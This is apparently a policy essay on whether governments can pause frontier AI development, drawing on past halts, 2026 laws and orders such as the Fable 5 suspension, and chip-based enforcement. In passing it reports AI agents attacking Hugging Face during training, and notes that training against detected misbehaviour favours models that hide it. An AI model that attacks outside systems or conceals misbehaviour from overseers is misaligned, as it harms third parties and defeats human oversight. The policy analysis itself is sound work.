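On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 218 to 204 to remove funding for the US supersonic transport (SST), and confirmed this in a roll call by 215 to 204 (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*). The League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives the first vote as 217 to 204 and the sum as $134 million. President Nixon telephoned wavering senators, but on 24 March the Senate also refused the money, by 51 to 46, despite pressure from the administration, trade unions and industry (The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*). The Senate would have restored the funding if three senators had changed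 sides.

The programme was nearly revived on 12 May, when the House reversed itself and voted 201 to 195 to continue funding, according to Voteview, an archive of congressional votes (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* (1971)). A week later the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove the $85.3 million (*92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1971)). A halt that depends on a small majority can easily be reversed, but this one held because continuing the funding required the approval of both chambers.

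Britain had much more trouble leaving Concorde. On 29 November 1962, it had agreed with France to share the work, costs and sales proceeds equally (text reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, 1962). The Labour government that took office in October 1964 faced a balance-of-payments crisis and wanted to cancel the aircraft. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the negotiations, ministers then discovered that the agreement was an international treaty, not a commercial contract. Withdrawing might bring heavy financial penalties, and officials argued that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing.

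The treaty itself set no such penalty. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, told Parliament on 18 November 1964 that it "does not provide for payment of indemnities in the event of termination", according to Hansard (1964), the official record of debates. Contractors could claim cancellation charges under their own contracts. The treaty also had no break clause, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1973), and no provision for one country to continue alone, according to Hansard (1974).

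The two accounts are compatible. Because the treaty did not set a penalty for withdrawing, France could have claimed damages for breach, and the British government did not know how much France would have won. A known penalty might have been easier to accept. Britain asked France only for an urgent review, and in January 1965 Britain agreed to continue with Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976.

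Whether each body could stop a programme alone mattered more than how many bodies were involved. Suppose each body has an independent 0.4 probability of wanting to stop a programme. Adding a second body raises the chance of a halt from 0.4 to 0.64 (1 − 0.6²) if either can stop it alone, but lowers it to 0.16 (0.4²) if both must agree. Either chamber could stop the American aircraft by withholding approval, whereas stopping Concorde in practice required the consent of both governments.

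The two aircraft differed politically as well as legally. France was committed to Concorde, and Britain had to consider its relations with France. Opponents of the American aircraft in 1971 also had the support of a growing environmental movement, which British ministers lacked when they tried to cancel Concorde in 1964. A treaty like Concorde's might not have saved the American aircraft, though it would have given Nixon a better argument for keeping it.

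### One funder and many laboratories

The pause on virus research most resembles a pause of several AI developers, because many laboratories did the work and one funder stopped much of it. The experiments were gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger ability. Some experiments had altered viruses to learn how a pandemic might begin. Supporters hoped this would help the world prepare, and critics feared an altered virus would escape.

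In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House announced that federal agencies would withhold money from some experiments on viruses. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, put this into effect on 17 October with its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). According to HHS, the federal health department, the pause covered experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or help them spread between mammals by droplets in the air.

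The official counts of affected projects differ. NIH at first identified 18 that might be covered, but HHS warned that the number could change because NIH had asked the researchers to check whether their experiments fitted the description. Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that seven projects later received exemptions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the NIH director, Francis Collins, told the New York Times that the pause had affected 21 projects, of which 10 gained exemptions over the following years. His figures probably include projects and exemptions that officials added after the first count. Subtracting the seven exemptions from the original 18 projects leaves 11 without one, the same number as in Collins's count.

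Officials exempted between 39 and 48 per cent of the projects from the pause, depending on the count. Some exemptions may have been sensible, since a broadly worded pause can cover work that is not very dangerous. But when a pause stops only part of the work it first covers, the people who grant exemptions have nearly as much influence as those who declared it.

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after about three years and two months. NIH had said from the start that the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy after a "robust and broad deliberative process", as Talha Burki reported in a medical journal. Under the new policy, a panel of independent experts had to assess the safety, benefits, risks and ethics of a dangerous proposal before the health department would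 consider funding it (BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017)). The pause could therefore end once the new procedure was finished, without anyone first having to show that the experiments had become safer.

The review panel has examined only four projects since then, according to HHS. The pause had interrupted two of them. During the pause, NIH let researchers on the interrupted projects spend the money on other work within the same grants, so laboratories could comply without laying off staff. That made the pause much less damaging to scientists than an outright loss of funding.

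The government could do all this without owning the laboratories or merging them, because they needed its money. It lacked this leverage over researchers with private or foreign funding. Most AI developers pay for their own work, so withholding grants would hardly slow them. A government would need to control something else they depend on, such as chips or permission to train.

### What decided the outcomes

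The table compares who could stop each programme and whether they wanted to.

| Programme | Who had to agree to stop | Did they want to? | Purpose | Did an outside body control the money? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | The president | No | To get the bomb before Germany, then to defeat Japan | Congress in law, but it didn't know what it was funding | Continued |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The president | No | To avoid falling behind the Soviet Union | Congress, whose leading members on the subject wanted the bomb | Went ahead |
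| American airliner, 1971 | A majority in either chamber of Congress | Yes, narrowly | To compete with Concorde and the Tu-144 | Congress | Stopped |
| Concorde, 1964 | In practice, two governments | Britain did, France did not | To build a supersonic airliner jointly | No, the two governments paid for it themselves | Continued |
| Virus experiments, 2014–17 | The White House and its funding agencies | Yes | To understand and prepare for pandemics | Federal agencies, for the laboratories | Partly paused |

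The two bombs weaken the argument that a single project would be easier to stop because fewer people need persuading. The ability to pause was high for both, because the president alone could have stopped the work, but the willingness was close to zero. The American airliner, by contrast, was cancelled only after its supporters had lost repeatedly in Congress. Britain in 1964 was willing to leave Concorde but doubted that it could.

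These cases don't show that a large group is more likely than one person to stop a programme. How much the decision-makers feared a rival explains the difference between the bombs and the airliner at least as well as how many of them there were. Officials thought they might need the bombs in a war, while the airliner was a commercial gamble. Congress would probably have voted by a large majority to pay for the hydrogen bomb.

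A merged AGI project with the official purpose of beating China would resemble the bomb projects more than the airliner in this respect, and probably in its secrecy too. Congress stopped the airliner after an open argument about its cost and its effects on the environment. In 1945, the War Department withheld comparable information about the atomic bomb from Engel. Legislators can make little use of their control over a project's budget if they don't know what the money is for.

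### How AGI differs from these programmes

Control over funding may give Congress less influence over a state AGI project than it had over the airliner. Boeing's aircraft had no paying passengers and depended on public funds for its development. A state AGI project might pay for much of its own research by selling access to its models. Congress could then refuse to fund the project without stopping it, unless the law required the project to hand over that income and request its budget each year.

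The Chicago scientists could accept the continued production of atomic bombs because a stored bomb does not explode by itself, and a president could still decide later whether to use it. A highly capable AI model, however, might do harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face. A government that waited until its model was finished to debate its use might be too late to prevent the harm.

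Governments also have less time to decide on an AGI pause than they had in these earlier cases. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project almost seven months before the first bomb test. Congress took about five months from the Senate's vote in December 1970 to settle whether to keep funding the supersonic airliner, and the pause in funding for some virus research lasted more than three years before it produced a policy. In 2026 the leading American AI companies were only a few months apart. An ordinary political struggle over whether to pause might last longer than the lead that would let a developer pause without being overtaken.

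Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour a pause. The hydrogen bomb's designers had to explode one to learn whether it would work, whereas AI developers can test a model at many points during its development and so have more chances to find evidence that might persuade them to stop. People could also keep using existing AI systems during a pause in training. Truman had no comparable compromise in 1945, because he had no earlier version of the bomb to fall back on.

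### Why famous cases can mislead

People remember the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. If Roosevelt had closed it in December 1944, it would now be an obscure wartime experiment, and few writers would cite it as evidence that governments can stop. Suppose, for illustration, that governments halt half of the dangerous or wasteful programmes they are asked to halt, but that the surviving programmes are four times as likely to become famous. Governments would then have halted only one in five of the famous programmes.

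Governments have cancelled plenty of programmes, which should be weighed against the bomb projects. In 1961 President Kennedy ended the American effort to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and in 1993 Congress abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator already under construction. Including other temporary halts, such as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the American ban on deepwater drilling in 2010, would also change the comparison. The list can also be biased towards pauses, since the virus pause is on it only because it was a pause. Nobody made a comparable record of the occasions when officials considered suspending a line of research and quietly decided against it.

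Five programmes are also too few to show which feature made the difference. A yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with stopping, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each programme, has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the two halted programmes from the other three. It could be present in only those two or absent from only those two. With four independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23 per cent. The rule "governments stop what they don't need for war" fits both bombs and the American airliner, but not Concorde.

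A better test would begin with a complete list of large state programmes from a given period, whether or not they became famous, and find every occasion on which an official, a legislator or a senior scientist formally proposed stopping one. Historians could then record who had the power to stop the programme, what those people wanted and what happened next. Weapons programmes would need separate treatment, because governments kept many of their records secret and may have destroyed the evidence of projects they abandoned early.

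## Can oversight let a government pause several developers at once?

In 2014 the US government stopped some work at virus laboratories by withholding grants. If a government can't stop AI companies that way, it needs another way to make them comply. How much power it needs over them depends on how much they can disobey before the pause fails.

### What five companies cost compared with one

If the same government would decide whether to order a pause in either case, merging the companies changes only how likely they are to comply. Let *g* be the chance that the government gives the order, and *r* the chance that each of *n* companies obeys it, independently of the others. The chance of a complete pause is then

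*g* × *r*ⁿ.

With *g* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.95, the chance of a pause is 0.285 for one company and about 0.23 for five, so a merger adds about five percentage points. Persuading the government can matter more. If *g* rose to 0.4 while the five companies stayed separate, the chance would be about 0.31.

Poor compliance greatly reduces the chance of a complete pause. If five companies each obey with probability 0.8, all five stop only about a third of the time, which lowers the chance of a complete pause to 0.10. Enforcement that raised each company's compliance to 0.95 would increase that chance to 0.23, almost the same as the 0.24 that would result from merging the companies into one and leaving compliance at 0.8.

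All this assumes that a merger leaves the government just as willing to give the order. With compliance at 0.95, the merger would make a pause less likely if *g* fell from 0.3 to below 0.244, a fall of about 19 per cent. That is a small margin, given the reasons officials might have for not halting their own project. It is smaller if the companies' decisions are linked, as they probably would be if all five received the same order on the same day with the same penalties. If a shared cause determined half their decisions, a fall of 9 per cent would be enough.

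The formula leaves out the risk that a court blocks the order. A private company can challenge the order, and a judge who agrees may free all five companies. If the order has an 80 per cent chance of surviving in court, the figure for five companies drops from 0.23 to 0.19. The managers of a state project could rarely sue their own government, and would have less reason to.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

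The American ban on deepwater drilling in 2010 tested whether companies would comply with a pause and whether the courts would uphold it. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. His order stopped drilling at 33 wells and barred new ones in more than 500 feet of water. Companies could still drill in shallow water and pump oil from finished wells, so the industry kept most of its income.

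No company is known to have defied the pause and kept drilling. If work on each of the 33 wells had independently had a 95 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of it stopping on all of them would have been only 18 per cent. Either the companies were almost certain to obey, or they shared a reason for obeying. One obvious reason is that they leased the seabed from the government and needed its permits for every later well.

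The order failed in court instead. Hornbeck Offshore, whose boats served the rigs, sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He ruled that the Interior Department had not shown why one rig's failure justified stopping every deepwater rig. The department's safety report also wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the six-month halt. They had reviewed a draft with a narrower recommendation, and several protested. The department's inspector general later traced the misleading wording to an edit by White House staff.

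Drilling still didn't resume. Salazar almost immediately promised a new order, and few companies would restart an expensive rig for what might be a couple of weeks. When an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling on 8 July, it noted that the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling in the meantime. On 12 July Salazar issued a second order, which selected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth and was supported by more evidence. It was due to expire on 30 November, but he lifted it on 12 October for companies that met new safety rules. The department did not approve the first new deepwater well under those rules until 28 February 2011, so the halt lasted about nine months in practice.

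A government can therefore stop many competing companies at once without owning them. But AI might lack several of the conditions that helped Salazar. A statute expressly let him suspend work on federal leases if that work threatened serious harm. The disaster had already happened, and oil was still pouring into the Gulf when Feldman ruled. Drilling is also slow, which protected the moratorium while it had no legal force. A developer can resume a training run from a saved copy of the weights within hours, so a three-week gap between two orders would matter much more when rivals are only months apart.

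### What the law allowed in late 2026

The European Commission has the clearest power over general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

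These powers apply to the sale of models in Europe. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run in California. An American company could also comply by withdrawing from Europe and continuing development at home, though it would lose a large market.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, but none lets state officials halt training. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, explains that the laws make developers publish their safety plans, describe the risks of new models and report serious incidents. He notes that xAI complies with the Californian law by publishing a cursory plan. Illinois also requires independent audits, but the developer pays the auditor, so auditors may compete for business by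 being lenient. The reports required by these laws might still give the federal government evidence for halting training.

No federal statute clearly authorises an agency to stop an American company from training a dangerous model. The law people most often mention is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used the act's information-gathering provisions in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, over objections that Congress had not written the act for that purpose. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

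A president who wanted a pause might argue that allocating facilities includes directing chips away from training. The companies would reply that Congress passed the Act to increase production, and would cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. No court has decided whether the Act authorises a pause. The Act fits nationalisation plans such as Ackerman's somewhat better, because it is more useful for directing production than for preventing it.

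The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, created no new legal power. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *‘Robust Internal Control’*, September 2026). An auditor could warn the government that a company's model was dangerous, but the accord gives officials no way to make the company stop.

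### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

In a letter on the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of Mythos's safeguards and offered it to fewer users. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Officials had previously asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it, one of them told Axios, in a remark repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

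The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were offline worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws, all of them already known and within the reach of other public models. It said that applying the same standard to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic meant this as an objection, but it also fairly describes how a government could pause every company's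 releases.

The department gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is its own export regulations, which let it notify a company that particular exports now need a licence.

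Both grounds are open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered nearly all foreigners. The department must also show that a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. Fable's users get answers but never see the weights or the code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials might reply that rivals can train a copy on a model's answers. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

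Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. A company other than Anthropic sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order before any court had decided the matter. Anthropic first regained permission to offer Mythos to some trusted American organisations, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in return Anthropic promised to find and address security problems, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

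The government soon held back a second developer. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, reports that officials approved those customers case by case. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The request came under an executive order of 2 June that invited companies to submit their best models for review before release. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the compulsory order against Anthropic came only ten days after this voluntary scheme.

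Within two weeks, one administration restricted the newest models of two competing developers. Anthropic refused a request but obeyed an order within hours. OpenAI accepted a request, perhaps because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. These two cases are weak evidence of how either company would respond to an order to stop for a year, since both expected to be selling again within weeks.

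Neither restriction paused training. Export law might help a little with such a pause, because giving foreign employees access to a model's weights probably counts as an export, so an order could lock many researchers out of a model their company was still building. But a company whose American staff trained a model on American chips and used it only in-house would be exporting nothing. A company that learned to verify its users' nationality could also keep selling to Americans.

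| Source of power | Can officials stop a release? | Can officials stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | No express power |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | No | No |
| US export controls | They can cut off foreigners, which in June meant everybody | No, but they may be able to bar foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | Disputed | Disputed |
| White House accord | No | No |

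Congress was considering a bill that would give an order like June's a stronger legal basis, though it would still apply only to foreigners. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of sensitive technology over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

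### Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals

After the Fable order, Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a detailed proposal Anthropic had already made, under which an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

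Amodei's essay of 30 November went further towards controlling development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wanted developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it in-house, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing. Officials could block training as well as release, and a qualified agency could extend the 60-to-90-day waiting period he wants in law (Freedom Bunker).

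Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait slows development more as AI research speeds up. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, it produces about three a year. Having to wait 60 to 90 days before starting the next would reduce that to about two. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would reduce output from twelve models a year to three or four. These figures exaggerate the effect, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

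The rule would also make a short delay the default. As long as officials left the law in place, the delay would apply each time without a new decision to pause. An agency with concerns could extend it without having to devise a legal justification at short notice.

Some critics thought the proposal too weak, including Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, who said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His claim has some support, since a 60-day wait would still allow six generations a year if building a model took no time. That is twice as many as the company in the example produces without any rule. In that case, the agency's power to extend the wait would matter more than the wait itself.

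On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wanted the test to be how well people could monitor what the model was doing, because models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

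The two companies differ over who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI relies on common standards but names no public authority to enforce them and doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke them. OpenAI complains in its essay that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and an agreement without inspectors would leave that problem unsolved. Amodei's plan would bind every covered company by law, which also avoids the antitrust difficulty. The plans could be combined, since Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure and an agency could use it as one of several tests.

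### The charge of regulatory capture

In regulatory capture, an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that people had accused Anthropic of this. Critics of his November plan made two versions of the charge, with different consequences for a pause.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let established developers write them and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also objected to making the regulator a single point of failure, since Amodei had proposed no checks on its officials. If he is right about newcomers, the rules would harm competition but might make a pause easier to enforce, because fewer companies would reach the frontier. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small firms at first, though a successful one would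 eventually cross them.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a new model might do. An agency with a history of approving models would find it awkward to declare the next one too dangerous. It might also depend on the companies for its technical staff and evidence. Capture of this kind would make a government less willing to pause development, even though it would still have the legal power to do so.

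Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to both versions. Bullock said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry-written draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would override some state laws and prevent the government from blocking a model unless it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agreed with much of the November essay but expected Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws in practice. He proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and publicly ask whether Anthropic supports it.

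### The bills in Congress

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed none of the laws that would settle these questions. That summer, the most developed federal framework was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

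Their draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, $100 million a year and the authority to license auditors. Those auditors would examine each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Developers that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Industry opponents feared for their trade secrets (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

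The draft would not clearly let anyone order a pause. Bullock found that a developer could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor, but might not have to act on the auditor's findings. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and Bullock thought this made it harmful overall as written. He still wanted Congress to pass an improved version, because an agency needs years to build expertise and could not do so during an emergency. An agency with trained inspectors would make a later pause more feasible, even if its powers were modest at first.

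Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a similar weakness. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, warns that the bill's override of state laws doesn't depend on its federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the override could survive and leave developers with fewer rules than before. The commentary also gives a reason to start inspections soon. Current models misbehave openly, but developers train them against the misbehaviour they detect, which tends to favour models whose misbehaviour is harder to see.

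The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. It would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The new Congress might be more favourable to restrictions after the Democrats' victory in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei wanted any federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

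### Why chips help with enforcement

To enforce a legal order to pause, a government must be able to find and stop a developer that ignores it. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that software lacks them. A finished model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Training a new one takes a great many specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a copied file.

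The number of chips a run needs is

*N* = *C* / (*f* × *u* × *t*),

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *f* is how many a chip can perform each second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Take a chip that manages 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, at 40 per cent of its full speed for 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's framework, needs about 3,200 such chips. A run of 10²⁷ needs about 320,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, those would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as 375,000 average American homes.

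A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Utilities know where it is, and satellites can photograph its cooling systems. The chips are also traceable, since Nvidia designs most of them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. A government could keep a register of large chip purchases, match it against known data centres and send inspectors to any that didn't account for their chips. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that tracking computing power and energy could make an international inspectorate workable.

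The government can also stop a run through the data centres. Several developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could disconnect a customer on official instructions. If a developer obeys with probability 0.8, and the government can cut off a disobedient one three times out of four, the run stops with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.95. At that level of compliance, merging five companies adds little to the chance of a pause.

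Inspectors would still have to know what the chips were doing, because developers use the same kind of chip to train models and to answer customers. Shutting down a whole data centre would stop both, but few governments would want to switch off products that hundreds of millions of people use. In pre-training, many thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to a single model, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers separately. Inspectors could look for that difference in a data centre's internal traffic, or limit how many chips an operator may connect. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

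The advantage also shrinks over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a run that needs 320,000 chips today would need about 12,000 after three years. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects such a decline and wants regulators to eventually replace computing thresholds with capability thresholds. A pause that relied on monitoring chips alone would need to cover smaller and smaller data centres, eventually including those of ordinary businesses.

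### Is strict control already centralisation?

An agency with all these powers would decide who could train a model, how large it could be and when the next one could start. This is the kind of control that the commenter told Davidson and Hadshar already amounted to centralisation. Le Pogam, who wants less regulation, makes much the same complaint about a single point of failure. After the Fable order, Transformer concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model, although Congress had never voted for a licensing system.

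Davidson and Hadshar's narrower definition, in which one project does the pre-training, fits older proposals better. In 2023 OpenAI suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, backed by a new organisation. OpenAI evidently saw these as different arrangements, even though both might put one authority in charge of the pace of development.

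Oversight differs from centralisation in what the authority can do besides stopping developers. A licensing agency can block a training run, but it has no models of its own to use or sell and cannot order a company to build one. The companies keep their own researchers, who can challenge the agency's judgement in court or in public. If the agency also assigned chips to each company, chose their research goals and held copies of their weights, the companies would be separate projects in name only. Using the Defense Production Act could move oversight towards centralisation, because the Act lets a president direct what companies make.

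Even so, oversight depends on a competent government. Davidson and Hadshar thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of racing between American companies, but said that good regulation is hard and might be very unlikely without a merger. They also noted that a well-run single project and well-regulated competitors both depend on the government doing a good job. Officials too careless to supervise several companies well would probably also run a single project badly.

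Under licensing, a company can train only if both it and the agency agree, whereas a state-run project usually doesn't need the agreement of two separate parties. If the company would choose to stop with probability 0.2, and the agency would independently order it to stop with probability 0.3, its training stops with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44, provided it obeys. Anthropic, for example, could delay a training run that no official had asked it to delay. But companies' own choices add almost nothing to the chance of a complete pause. If five companies each had an independent 0.2 chance of choosing to stop, all five would do so about three times in 10,000, and the rest of the time someone would have to order them to.

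## How does centralising in one country affect whether rival countries pause?

Even if the US government could stop every American developer, it couldn't order Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop. Supporters of a single American project think it could get far enough ahead of China for the US to pause safely on its own. Critics think the attempt would push China to race harder, steal the project's work or attack the project.

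### How a lead buys time

A country nine months ahead of its rival can stop for six months and still be three months ahead when it resumes. A country three months ahead would end up three months behind after the same pause. Officials who believe that losing the race would be a disaster might accept a pause in the first case but not in the second.

This assumes that the rival keeps going at its usual speed. More generally, the lead that remains after a pause is

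*L* − *s* × *d*,

where *L* is the lead at the start and *d* is the length of the pause, both in months, and *s* is the rival's speed during the pause as a multiple of its usual speed. A rival that relies on studying the leader's newest models will slow down when there are no new ones to study, so its *s* is below 1. ChinaTalk's estimate that the American lead would roughly double if Chinese developers could no longer learn from American work suggests that this effect could be large. If the rival gets more chips or uses AI to automate its research, *s* could be above 1.

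The table shows the lead that remains after a six-month pause. A negative number means that the country has fallen behind.

| Lead at the start | Rival at half speed | Rival at usual speed | Rival at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 9 months | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 15 months | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Officials would have to guess both numbers. If the American lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a six-month pause might use up anywhere from half to all of it. A longer lead would remove one of leaders' best reasons for refusing to pause, but it would not make them want to pause, especially if they had created the project to beat China.

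### Would a merger lengthen the lead?

The main way a merger could lengthen the lead is by pooling chips. Five equal companies that pooled all their chips could immediately start a training run five times as large as any of them could manage alone. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, roughly the rate that the research group Epoch AI has measured in the past, a single company would need about 14 months to reach that size (ln 5 ÷ ln 4 = 1.16 years). The real gain would happen only once, and it would be smaller than this because many of the chips are busy serving customers and some progress comes from better methods.

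Davidson and Hadshar list several effects that could cancel this gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States could. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off TSMC's chips.

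In an invented example, pooling chips extends a country's lead over China from nine months to 15. Over the next two years, the merged project works 10 per cent more slowly than the separate companies would have, which shortens the lead by 2.4 months, and China works 15 per cent faster, which shortens it by another 3.6. The lead is then back to nine months, and both countries have spent two years preparing for a national contest.

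Theft could shorten the lead much more suddenly. Davidson and Hadshar think a merged project's weights would be harder to steal, because attackers would have fewer security systems to try and the government would help to defend them. But China would have a stronger motive to steal the weights and might try sooner, before the defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

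A country may not notice that a rival has stolen its best model. If it thought it was nine months ahead, it could pause for six months while the rival improved the stolen copy. Strong security therefore helps a pause partly by letting officials trust their own estimate of the lead. Overall, Davidson and Hadshar expect centralising to intensify the race with China without making the United States much more likely to reach AGI first.

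### Spending the lead on safety

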